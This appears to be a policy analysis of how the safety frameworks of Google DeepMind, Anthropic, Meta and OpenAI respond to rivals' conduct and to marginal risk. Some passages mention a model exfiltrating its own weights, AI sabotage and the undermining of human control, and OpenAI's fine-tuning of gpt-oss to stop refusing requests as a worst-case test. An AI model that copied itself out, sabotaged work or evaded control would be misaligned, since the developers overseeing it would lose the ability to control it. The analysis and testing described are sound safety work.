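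Even so, these figures don't support the words "only if". In the two-developer case, acting alone cuts the risk by two fifths, from 36 percent to 21.6 percent. The benefit is larger if the harm depends on how many groups obtain a model, because the expected number of thefts falls by 45 percent, from 0.4 to 0.22. Google DeepMind recommends RAND's fourth level for a model that can fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams, but warns of "substantial innovation costs", and the figures don't show whether the benefit justifies them. Since version 2.0 it has insisted that this level "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole".

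A better argument than the one about social value is that strict security could make a careful developer fall behind. It slows researchers down, because fewer people can handle the weights and every experiment has to pass through more controls. If the careful developer loses its lead, the most capable model in the world may end up with a company that guards it badly. Google DeepMind didn't make this argument in its framework. The argument is a good reason to want a common standard, but it justifies refusing to act alone only if the delay is long enough for the careful developer to lose its lead.

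### A developer in the lead, and dangers that start at home

The theft example assumes that both models offer the same help. If only one developer's model can do the dangerous thing, a thief has no alternative, so cutting that developer's chance of theft from 20 to 2 percent cuts the total chance by the full 18 percentage points, whatever the others do. A developer that discovers a new danger in its own model will often be in this position, at least for a few months. Version 2.0 made no exception for this case.

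The later versions of the framework better handle the case where Google is ahead. If no other model has similar capabilities, Google would normally have to meet the recommended security level. It still has some discretion, because it may call its security adequate on grounds the framework doesn't list, and a model with a similar "risk profile" can also serve as the comparison. Google also has to judge its lead correctly, because if it overestimated its rivals, it would wrongly think a thief could get similar capabilities elsewhere.

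The argument is weakest where the danger comes from the model itself. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote that dealing effectively with AI systems that deliberately undermine human control "requires the application of safeguards to all AI systems reaching critical capabilities". Removing the risk entirely would require this, but, as with OpenAI's clause, a company keeps most of the benefit of controlling its own model even if a rival is careless. Google DeepMind removed the sentence in version 3.0.

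Version 3.1 partly reflects this difference. The safeguards on rivals' models are on the list of factors Google DeepMind may consider when deciding whether to deploy a model that could be misused, but not on the matching list for AI research and misalignment.

The framework does not treat security separately in this way. It says that securing the weights also protects against "the model exfiltrating itself", that is, copying its own weights out of the company's systems. Yet it applies the same test to these dangers, accepting security because it matches a rival's. Weak security at another company might make Google's less useful against outside thieves, but it does nothing to stop Google's own model from getting out. Google DeepMind could fix this by limiting the comparison to theft by outsiders.

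### Who makes the comparison

Because Google can't inspect a rival's security directly, it would have to rely on public statements, reported breaches and whatever companies share privately.

Outsiders also know little about who at Google would make this judgement. Version 2.0 named three internal councils that could approve plans for a model near a threshold. Version 3.1 refers only to "the appropriate governance function" and describes the company's internal structure in a single paragraph. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an assessment by a researcher at the AI governance think tank GovAI, complains that readers can't learn who may block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

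The same researcher considered version 3.1 a meaningful improvement overall. The framework now tracks some risks at a lower level of harm, and its recommended security for biological, cyber and manipulation risks now covers insiders and well-resourced criminals. But the researcher found that the framework relies on internal judgement, with limited outside accountability. The assessment doesn't discuss the passage on industry adoption. Google DeepMind appears not to have replied publicly to this critique or the earlier ones.

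On 30 September 2026 Google announced that it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its newest and most powerful model, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google was evidently willing to give up some business for safety before any rule required the whole field to do the same. However, restricting who may use a model is a different safeguard from guarding its weights, and it is easier to reverse.

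Google's most expensive security level, the fourth RAND level, applies once a model can replace a whole research team at about the same cost. That point has probably not been reached. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Models were automating some components of the work, but people remained involved, so Google has apparently not yet had to choose between adopting the level alone and waiting for the rest of the industry.

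## Anthropic's policy on competitors, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has made some allowance for reckless rivals since its first version in September 2023. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, but reserved the right to lower those safeguards in response to other developers' actions. It now promises more modest safeguards regardless of what others do, and commits to delays only if it is clearly ahead or if all its close rivals are demonstrably careful.

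### The exceptions of 2023 and 2024

The original policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to need a level that the company could not yet provide. Anthropic described ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. The ASL-3 safeguards deal mainly with people of modest skill and means who want chemical or biological weapons. Announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had expected some of the later safeguards to be too much for one company, and had hoped that governments would see the danger by then and help.

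The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the think tank GovAI, quote Anthropic's example of a "clearly bad actor" scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent unless somebody stops it. AI also had to be useful in stopping it. Ordinary competition would not have met this test. Selling an unfiltered model to win customers is careless, but Anthropic could hardly stop a rival from doing so by removing its own filters.

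A footnote in version 2.0, of October 2024, contained a much broader exception. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without "equivalent" measures. In that case, Anthropic would invest significantly in arguing for regulation to the US government. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, adds that the rival's actions had to pose a serious risk to the world and that Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own.

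OpenAI's clause, published six months later, rests on the same reasoning about marginal risk. Anthropic's footnote was looser because it could apply before the rival had crossed the threshold and did not require Anthropic to stay more protective than the rival. But OpenAI's clause does not require the company to seek regulation.

Anthropic revised the policy twice in 2025, and its change log lists no change to the footnote. On its first page, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Much of the later dispute arose because anyone who read only that page would have seen a firm promise and not known that it had an exception.

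### What version 3.0 made conditional

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separated the safeguards Anthropic plans to provide alone from those it thinks the whole industry needs. Anthropic still argues for the industry-wide safeguards and uses them to plan its own work, but wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table summarises both lists from Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July and appears to be the newest version.

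| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for all leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| People with basic technical training get significant help with chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| AI replaces the rare experts needed for novel weapons | Extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying routes | The same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security near RAND's fourth level |
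| AI with access to sensitive work could sabotage it | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, and on how the company monitors them | A strong argument that AI will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| AI automates or dramatically speeds up AI research | Research on security, logs of all critical development work, tests of the models' behaviour, and reports with outside review | A strong argument covering state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

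Anthropic's own plans are firmest for weapons that people with basic training might make, because it already has protections against them. It expects to meet the industry standard for those weapons, and for sabotage, without waiting for other developers. Its unconditional promises are weakest for AI that automates research, where it thinks the danger is greatest. It wrote that it could not guarantee safety by itself at that stage, and many of its plans for it come from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals that Anthropic describes as targets, not hard commitments.

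Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. It weakened its promises about future ones, especially security at RAND's fourth level, which the old policy called the ASL-4 security standard. It also removed the language implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable.

Anthropic's main reason was the collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. The argument depends on how much good a careful company does by staying at the frontier. Anthropic asserts this benefit but has no obvious way to measure it.

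A second reason was that testing had not clearly shown whether the risk was high or low. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests was not good evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Findings this uncertain were a weak basis for persuading governments or the rest of the industry to act.

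Anthropic also wrote that governments had moved slowly, and that some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company. It cited RAND's judgement that the fifth level of security, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible". This example is weaker support than it seems, because the security Anthropic moved to its industry-wide list is mostly at the fourth level.

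Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, made a stronger version of the argument in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay published the same day. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed thieves by then, except by pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. He thought neither was a good idea for Anthropic on the merits.

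He also thought the old policy gave people the wrong incentives. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, it would have to adopt very burdensome safeguards or stop, so its staff had a reason to conclude that the model had not crossed it. This is a serious problem for any framework that relies on early detection, because the company that runs the test also bears the consequences of an alarming result. Anthropic could have avoided this burden by defining ASL-4 to be easy to meet, but it wrote that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

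### The promises in Appendix A

Anthropic put its competitor clauses in Appendix A, which describes three scenarios. Under two of them, Anthropic may have to delay, but only if a "highly capable" model is involved. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

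Doubling the speed is a demanding test. In Anthropic's example, better algorithms and more computing power together make a normal year's progress equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. A year at double speed would contain two such years of progress, equivalent to an 81-fold increase. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the test is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors keep the overall pace unchanged. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #193* that Anthropic had written in a share filing that it might "imminently" meet its definition of dramatic acceleration.

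Under this definition, if only Anthropic had a model that could stand in for the few hundred specialists able to design a novel biological weapon, Appendix A would not require Anthropic to delay it unless the model also met the test for automated research. This would be true however far behind its rivals were. Anthropic would still apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3, but would not have to meet the higher standard it recommends for such a model.

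Anthropic considers itself in the lead when it has a highly capable model, or will have one imminently, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will have one soon. It must then have a strong argument, along the lines of its industry-wide recommendations, that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will delay development and deployment until it can make that argument, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

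This promise covers a case that Google DeepMind's 2025 condition left open, in which only one company has the dangerous model. But its terms make a delay easier to end than to start. Anthropic needs clear evidence of its lead before the duty applies, while a change in its belief is enough to end it. Rivals keep their best models private for months, so clear evidence that none of them is close would be hard to get.

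Delaying also shrinks the lead that justifies the delay. Suppose Anthropic is nine months ahead and needs fourteen months to make its models safe enough. After six months of waiting, its lead has shrunk to three months. If Anthropic no longer considers a three-month lead significant, it may resume with eight months of safety work still to do. Anthropic did not define "significant", so outsiders cannot calculate how long it would wait.

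Anthropic must also act if its competitors have strong safety measures. This requirement applies if Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can argue convincingly that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic will then match or exceed these companies' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can judge, and delay its own highly capable models until it can do so.

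Mowshowitz objects that being "as responsible as the least responsible major rival" is no comfort. That is an unfair description of this promise, which applies only when even the least responsible of the close rivals can make a strong case for safety. The word "all" is a bigger weakness. If four competitors can make the case and a fifth cannot, Anthropic has no duty under this promise to match the four, so one careless company can change Anthropic's obligations, as it can under OpenAI's clause.

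The evidence would have to come mainly from the competitors themselves. Anthropic acknowledges in Appendix A that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. Karnofsky wrote that if Anthropic gained strong assurance against catastrophe from misaligned AI, he would expect it to publish its evidence or share it privately with the relevant companies. He thinks that if others did the same, promises of this kind could do a lot to prevent a race to the bottom.

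The remaining scenario, "general upleveling", concerns individual safeguards and isn't limited to highly capable models. It applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that one competitor has a significantly better safeguard, and could adopt it at no greater cost or effort than the competitor. For example, a competitor might develop an inexpensive account-monitoring method that catches far more attempts to build weapons. Anthropic would then make "a significant effort" to match it, but would not necessarily delay anything.

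Williams and Freund welcome this promise because it helps good practice spread, and they encourage other companies to copy it. A single careful rival can trigger the promise, even if every other company is careless. The cost condition could still exclude expensive safeguards, especially where a larger company already has the necessary equipment or staff.

### Close rivals that cannot show they are safe

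None of these promises requires a delay in the situation that worried Anthropic enough to rewrite the policy. Suppose Anthropic and companies B and C are all within weeks of a highly capable model, and B can show that it has contained the risks but C cannot. Anthropic has no clear lead, and not all of its close rivals are demonstrably safe. Anthropic might have to work on copying one of B's better safeguards, but it could keep training and releasing models in the meantime.

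The outcome is the same if C is perfectly safe but secretive, because Anthropic would lack strong evidence about C and the duty to match would not apply. Under the 2024 footnote, Anthropic's required safeguards stayed in place unless it concluded that a rival lacked equivalent ones, so a lack of evidence led to more caution. Williams and Freund rightly observe that Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection that it might lower, and now starts from a lower level that it will raise if others do or if it has a clear lead.

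Even in this case, Anthropic would keep its ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons and continue to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In these reports it must assess the danger in absolute terms and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. However, Williams and Freund note that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to keep its unconditional commitments.

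Anthropic must meet extra requirements if it thinks that AI systems like its own are creating a high level of risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that it adds little to that risk. It must report what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

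OpenAI's framework has no equivalent rule for baseline risk in an ordinary release decision. But Anthropic's rule governs how the company decides and what it discloses, and does not set a level of risk at which the company must stop. Outsiders must review a Risk Report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has made significant redactions, or if the trust asks for a review. Since April the trust has had to approve the choice of reviewers.

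In version 3.1, of 2 April 2026, Anthropic addressed the gap by adding to Appendix A that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the scenarios do not cover. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) called this a clarification, since it had been equally free to pause under version 3.0. That is correct, but it also means the sentence adds little. Anthropic is still free not to pause, and it did not name a danger that would make it stop.

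Anthropic has since used the freedom at least once. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely.

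### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The critics' best evidence is what Anthropic's staff said about the old policy. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently had not read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company even if it later wanted to back out. He argues that this benefited Anthropic because people concerned about AI risk became more willing to work there or to leave it alone.

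Anthropic's defenders cite the policy's text. Karnofsky wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. When commenters under his essay said that people had planned their careers around the promise, he agreed that this was probably partly true, but said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. Hubinger maintains that he had only described the policy's limits, and had not said that Anthropic would never change them.

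Mowshowitz has a good answer to the argument from the text. Anthropic had presented the old exception as an emergency measure for when a rival was already creating a serious danger. Version 3.0 allows Anthropic to be the first to cross a threshold without the safeguards it recommends, before any rival has done anything wrong. The lead scenario limits this for highly capable models, but only when Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else is close. The earlier footnote cannot fully excuse the change, because it allowed Anthropic to lower safeguards only in response to others.

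Some Anthropic employees agree with part of the criticism. Drake Thomas, who prefers the new policy, wrote that much of the 2023 text and many staff statements had made the commitments seem more ironclad than they proved to be. He called this poor judgement that deserved criticism, including of himself. Karnofsky also wished the original policy had not given such a strong impression of unilateral commitments.

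Habryka, one of the critics, calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, although he thinks the company should stop scaling up its models for other reasons. But he says people who break a promise should be held accountable even when breaking it is sensible. Mowshowitz agrees, and thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to choose between the policy and a release. He now treats everything in the policy as a statement of intent. He has promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever takes a long pause that significantly hurts the company.

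It is harder to establish that Anthropic dropped the commitment because it had begun to constrain the company, though the timing looks suspicious. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but wrote that this was becoming more difficult to rule out confidently. Version 3.0 then replaced that threshold with a much higher one.

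But the old threshold required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk from models pursuing goals of their own, and crossing it would not by itself have forced a pause. Anthropic had just published a report on that subject for Opus 4.6. Karnofsky says he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and Thomas says staff could see early discussion of something like it a month earlier. The evidence is consistent with Anthropic expecting the commitment to become very hard to keep within a year or two and withdrawing it beforehand. That is less damning than dropping it at the last minute, but the critics' point about reliability still holds, because people want a commitment mainly for the times when it is hard to keep.

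Supporters of the change also argue that a promise to stop unilaterally was never credible, so outsiders should not have relied on it. Karnofsky does not believe that a policy like this would make any leading AI company slow down much on its own. Williams and Freund had also thought a pause unlikely, so they were less troubled than others when Anthropic dropped the commitment.

Karnofsky thinks that a pause in the political climate of early 2026 would have made Anthropic look deluded and encouraged its competitors, some of which would have seen an opportunity. He adds that the leading company is in the best position to propose a joint slowdown, so a company that falls behind may lose influence over one. Williams and Freund argue, however, that a pause would be a credible signal that the danger was serious, and might prompt the collective action that Anthropic complains is missing. They doubt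 that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while defending a release would have the same effect.

Which effect is larger probably depends on the evidence Anthropic could show at the time. A pause might persuade many people if a model had nearly caused a disaster, but nobody if the evidence was an ambiguous biology test. Karnofsky accepts that stopping alone could be right in some circumstances, and has a private document describing them. He declined to turn it into a commitment because he doubts that anyone can write rules in advance to identify the right cases. Such rules are hard to write, but while the document stays private, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic is ignoring its own criteria.

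One commenter under Karnofsky's essay disputed the underlying assumption that some developers are cautious and must not fall behind incautious ones. The commenter argued that caution depends on what a company does, so a company that drops its restraints to keep pace with a reckless rival is no longer cautious. Anthropic's best reply is that caution involves more than pace, and that it can move as fast as its rivals while still filtering its models better, publishing more about their dangers and spending more on safety research. This reply is weaker for risks that only delay would reduce, such as the risk of releasing a model before anyone understands how it behaves.

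Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive after studying it more closely. They compare three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused, but in its view it would then have lost its influence. It could have kept the promise and used the footnote when needed, but this would have given it an incentive to claim that its marginal risk was small even if it wasn't. They prefer the third option, which is to drop the promise openly and add other measures.

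The middle option's drawback remains, because Anthropic may still justify a release by its small marginal risk and so has a reason to underestimate that risk. The new policy improves matters by making this more visible and involving the board, but the company still judges the risk itself. Williams and Freund make the same criticism of the new transparency measures in general, which they compare to Anthropic grading its own homework. They would have liked more unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before the release of very capable models.

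They also worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything comparable to the Risk Reports. Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, was concerned that without a fixed threshold that halts development, danger could rise gradually without any single moment that sets off an alarm.

Karnofsky hopes that ambitious but achievable public goals will drive more safety work than requirements nobody expects to meet. There is some early evidence for this. Anthropic reported in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that on 6 October, almost three months ahead of its target, it had finished an automated system for finding ways round its biological weapons filters. The goal was to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic set this goal and judged the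 result itself, and it would not have had to delay a model if it had failed.

Anthropic has partly addressed another of Williams and Freund's criticisms, that a company which blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Its October roadmap included a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Amodei outlined possible legislation in November.

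When asked why the commitments in Appendix A were so vague and weak, Karnofsky replied that they were meant to signal intentions, not to solve the coordination problem, and that their benefits and drawbacks were both probably small. He did not want Anthropic to promise a pause whenever it lacked proof of its rivals' good conduct, because the company knows too little about them and might have to make a very damaging pause that nobody thought wise. The wording of the three scenarios has not changed since February.

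## Judging a model's risk against what rivals have already released

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each wrote openly about how rivals' conduct might affect their own. A framework can depend on rivals just as much without mentioning them if the developer counts only marginal risk, the danger its model adds beyond what people can already get. Marginal risk then helps determine whether the model crosses a threshold. A model below the threshold needs no special safeguards, so the developer has nothing to relax or announce, and no floor applies.

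Whether a model reaches a risk threshold depends largely on the baseline, meaning the tools that testers compare the model with. If the baseline changes with what is currently available, as Amazon's does, a rival's release can make the threshold harder to reach.

### Meta's "uniquely enable" test

Meta (2025) used a moving baseline in its *Frontier AI Framework*, dated 3 February 2025. The framework started from catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill, and described threat scenarios that could lead to them. Meta would stop developing a model if it was "critical", meaning that it would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios and Meta could not mitigate the risk. A model was "high" if it gave significant help towards a scenario without enabling it, and Meta would not release it until mitigations had reduced the risk to "moderate".

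Meta did not want to treat a model as dangerous merely because it had a particular skill. That is reasonable, since a model that explains textbook biology may give users nothing they could not get from the textbook. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes outcome-based thresholds of this kind as an emerging approach and notes that capability thresholds alone may miss how people would use a system after its release.

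*Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, a critique by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, called the word "uniquely" unclear and asked whether a model would still count if another model could enable the same scenario. Meta's list of definitions largely answers the question. A model met the critical threshold if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model", so Meta's model was not critical if an attacker could do the same thing with a rival's.

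Suppose Meta discovers in March that its unreleased model lets small groups with little training consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols, one of the company's threat scenarios. No other model can do this, and Meta has no adequate mitigation, so the model is critical. In April a rival publishes the weights of a model with the same ability. Because the scenario could now occur without Meta's model, that model is no longer critical, even though it has not changed.

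The model could drop all the way to moderate, and Meta could then release it. A high rating would still keep it off the market. Meta measured significant help partly through uplift studies, and it defined the control group as people with existing resources, including "existing AI models". Say that novices complete 5 percent of the relevant tasks with textbooks and the internet, 40 percent with Meta's model and 39 percent with the rival's. Meta's model provides 35 percentage points of uplift in March but only 1 point in May, when the control group can also use the rival's model.

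The wording of the high level would not have prevented this, because it covered models that helped with a scenario but did not enable it. A model that enabled a scenario, though not uniquely, fitted neither upper level.

Rivals' releases could even lead Meta to remove a danger from its framework. Meta included only "net new" outcomes, meaning those that nobody could yet bring about with existing tools at the same scale or cost, or with the same skills. It said it might delete outcomes that no longer met its criteria. After the rival's release in April, Meta could argue that small groups already had the means to make these weapons. Meta's own earlier models were also existing tools, so a company that released models often enough could raise its own baseline.

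A rival's release would not have lowered a model's risk level automatically. Meta acknowledged that the science of testing was too weak to give a definite figure for uplift, and it left the final assessment to senior staff, who could have kept a model at the higher level. There appears to be no public case of Meta reclassifying a model because of a rival's release.

### What Meta changed in 2026

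In April 2026 Meta replaced the document with version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, and made "substantially contribute to" the main standard. A model meets this standard if it is "a material factor" in the outcome. The model an attacker chooses can be a material factor even if another would have worked equally well, so Meta's model in the example would still count as high risk after the rival's release. Meta also changed the baseline for net new outcomes to what people could do "without access to general-purpose AI". The cyber scenarios likewise compare an attack's cost or duration with what would be feasible without frontier AI.

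Meta has kept some of the old approach. A model can still be critical because it would uniquely enable a scenario in a way that Meta cannot mitigate. The model in the example would therefore be critical in March but only high after the rival's release in April. That change would lift a condition on further development but leave the conditions on deployment in place. The definition of an uplift study also still gives the control group existing AI models, so a tester who followed it literally could again find little uplift from a dangerous model. Meta could fix this by excluding general-purpose AI there too.

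Meta also replaced "Do not release" at the high level with "Deploy with mitigations", and "Stop" at the critical level with "Develop with Mitigations". The 2025 version already allowed Meta to proceed once it had found adequate mitigations, so the change is smaller than the wording suggests. How much protection the new version gives depends on what Meta accepts as adequate. In one illustration, a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time on a test of dangerous biology requests, and at least 40 percent of the time when testers attack its defences. That standard doesn't depend on what rivals have released, but a model could meet it while giving unsafe answers to 60 percent of the requests made under attack.

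Refusals protect even less when a company publishes a model's weights, because users can train them away. Meta's framework therefore requires tests of open-weight models to consider attackers who retrain them. The company still promoted open-source access when it released a model for developers in August 2026, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). But Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, which it released soon afterwards.

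### Baselines at other developers

Other developers differ on whether a rival's release can change their thresholds. The table compares their standards for biological danger, drawing partly on passages METR collected in December 2025.

| Developer | Standard | Does a rival's release change it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Meaningful help to novices beyond the tools of 2021 | No |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Additional severe harm compared with a baseline without generative AI | No |
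| Amazon | Help beyond other publicly available research and tools | Yes |
| xAI | Share of restricted questions that the model answers | No |
| Meta, 2025 | Whether the model uniquely enables a scenario, or gives significant uplift | Yes |
| Meta, 2026 | Whether the model substantially contributes to a scenario | Mostly no |

xAI's threshold depends only on its own model's answers, so it is not a marginal-risk test. Amazon's standard is the closest to Meta's old one, though it doesn't require a model to be the only possible cause of an attack.

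One drawback of a fixed baseline is that it goes out of date. By 2026 hardly anyone planning an attack was limited to the tools of 2021, so a model can cross OpenAI's threshold while adding little to what attackers already have. OpenAI accounts for this later, when it considers other companies' models in deciding whether its safeguards are sufficient. It still has to examine those safeguards whenever a model crosses the threshold.

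### OpenAI's release of gpt-oss

OpenAI applied both kinds of test in August 2025, when it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Anyone could download and modify them, and OpenAI could not add protections later or withdraw access. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model in its ordinary form was below the High threshold in all three of the company's risk areas. OpenAI then examined whether attackers could raise it to High by training it further, and whether its release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

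In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated a well-funded attacker. They made versions of the larger model that almost never refused a request, and fine-tuned them to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They compared the biology version with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), and both versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High.

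In biology, the fine-tuned model scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and below it on the others. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but often by a small margin. In separate tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, the fine-tuned model scored about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model.

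The cyber version improved little and stayed below o3. Without hints, no model completed any of the simulated attacks on computer networks. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the fine-tuned models did not reach High in either area.

The comparison with open models was less clear. Wallace and colleagues found that on most biological tests at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before the extra training. They concluded that the release might slightly increase biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. These findings "contributed to" the decision to release, and the researchers wrote that OpenAI put more emphasis on the comparison than in earlier releases because it could do so little after publishing the weights.

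Even so, OpenAI's fine-tuned models had already passed its own test by staying below High, so the comparison with rivals could only have given the company a reason to hold back. This is a much safer use of marginal risk than Meta's, where a rival's release could take a model out of the category that required protection.

Rivals' releases lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss while OpenAI was still assessing it. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Other developers then released Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI added them to the comparison and found that they were capable enough that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the frontier.

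The comparison made gpt-oss look riskier relative to rival models than it was, because OpenAI didn't fine-tune the rivals for dangerous tasks and so underestimated what attackers could do with them. On the other hand, the researchers had limited training data and simple tools, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. On some tests, the margin of error was several percentage points, as large as the differences they were trying to measure, and could have skewed the results either way.

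Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to use. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single high-end graphics processor and the smaller one on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. If an equally capable rival model needed much more expensive hardware, gpt-oss could give more people the same help. The researchers acknowledged that such factors might matter, but treated scores as the only measure of marginal risk.

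Outside experts reviewed the method before the release and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as most urgent. Seventeen of the 22 came from METR (2025), which described its review as intentionally narrow. OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR concentrated on whether attackers could bring the model to High. Its review therefore offers little independent support for the comparison with other open models.

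### When small additions accumulate

A limit on added risk can permit every step of a large increase. Suppose attackers have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year with the tools now available, and developers agree not to release any model that would raise the current risk by more than 10 percent. Ten developers then release one model each, in turn, and each model raises the current risk by 5 percent.

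| Releases so far | Yearly risk | Increase caused by the latest release | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 1.10% | 5% | 10.25% |
| 5 | 1.28% | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 1.63% | 5% | 63% |

All ten developers comply, yet the total risk rises by about 63 percent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). If they had measured from the original 1 percent, the second release would have broken the limit. Poor measurement makes this worse, because a test with a margin of error of several points may not detect a 5 percent increase, so each developer could honestly report that its model added nothing.

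Wallace and colleagues recognised this problem in their own study, warning that a series of open releases could gradually push the frontier to High or Critical without any obvious jump. They advised developers to consider absolute risk too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also supports stating a maximum acceptable risk explicitly, because outsiders can then see when a company weakens it.

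Defenders of marginal risk reply that if attackers can already download an equally capable model, a company that withholds its own deprives researchers and businesses of a useful tool and barely hinders the attackers. This is correct when the two models really are equivalent. If the risk is already 1 percent, releasing one model that adds no risk, or ten of them, leaves it at 1 percent.

The two arguments therefore apply to different releases. The reply is right about a model that gives attackers no more help than they can already get equally cheaply and easily. Accumulation is a problem when each model is slightly better, cheaper or easier to misuse than the last, as is usual when developers compete. By OpenAI's account, gpt-oss may have added a little biological capability, which would put it in this second group. That addition was easier to accept because the model was still below OpenAI's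 High threshold. The same small increase from a model just under the threshold would deserve much more caution.

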